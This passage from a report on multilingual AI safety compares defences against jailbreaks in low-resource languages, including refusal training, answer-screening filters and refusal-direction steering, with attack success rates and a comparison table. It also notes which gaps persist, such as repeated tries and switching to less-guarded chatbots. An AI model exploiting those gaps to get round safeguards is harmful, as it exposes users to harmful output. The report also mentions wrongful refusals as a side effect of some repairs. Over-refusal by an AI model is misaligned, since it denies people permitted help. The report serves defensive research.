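The team also had an AI judge score how safely models responded in the ten languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100, compared with 98.8 in English, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2, compared with 76.0 in English. The judge was another GPT-5.6 model, so its scores may be biased towards Luna, but the result suggests that at least one recent commercial model is nearly as safe on single requests in these languages as in English.

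Screening answers is useful against jailbreaks because a user can disguise a question but still needs a readable answer. Atil and colleagues trained a small classifier that recognised unsafe answers effectively, although they found that simple defences worked better for some models and languages than others.

### Adjusting the internal state

The last repair strengthens the model's refusal signal as it runs, without retraining it. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier that does this with 64 examples per language. It worked well in Gemma but less well in Llama, and it noticeably raised wrongful refusals only in Qwen.

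The refusal direction has to come from a language in which the model already refuses. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that directions from English and Belarusian worked across many languages, while those from Bashkir and Tajik had little or no effect in any language, even on each other. Even an English direction may have little refusal signal to strengthen in some languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found that, in most of its African-language tests, small models kept less than a tenth of the refusal signal they had in English.

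Results can also change with the test. When Qin and colleagues applied a method of this kind to Qwen 3 8B, the average attack success rate rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.5 percent. Lemofouet and colleagues review a more selective method, Soteria, which adjusts only the parts of a model most responsible for harmful output in each language. It sharply reduced harmful answers and preserved language quality.

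### How the repairs compare

| Repair | Data needed | Who can apply it | Evidence | Against a group that keeps trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual refusal training | Thousands of examples per language | The developer, or anyone who can retrain an open-weight model | Large gains on small models; wrongful refusals vary widely | Lowers the chance of success per try |
| Transfer with little data | Translated requests, or none | The same | Promising tests on small models | Probably similar, but less tested |
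| Safety data in the main learning phase | Special text in each language | Only a developer training a new model | No direct test | Unknown |
| Translation before screening | A translation system | Any company that hosts a model | Good for toxic text in most low-resource languages | Can alert reviewers, but misses local terms |
| Multilingual filters | Labelled examples, or written rules for a general-purpose model | Any company that hosts a model | Most lose accuracy in African languages | Can alert reviewers and screen answers |
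| Adjusting the internal state | As few as 64 examples per language | Whoever runs the model | Strong in one model, weaker in others | Little tested |

Fixes that change the model help most against someone who tries once. After the training by Neuwinger and colleagues, the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 15.9 to 2.0 percent. If tries were independent, a user's chance of getting at least one harmful answer in twenty tries would have fallen from 97 to 33 percent. The researchers also found that testing only one version of each template missed about half of the templates that could produce a harmful answer.

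Filters have an advantage over refusal training because they can leave a record on the account even when they don't block a request, so repeated attempts can lead to a ban. That requires someone who can assess requests in Hausa, and a group with accounts on several chatbots can still switch to one whose company hasn't extended its safeguards to the language.
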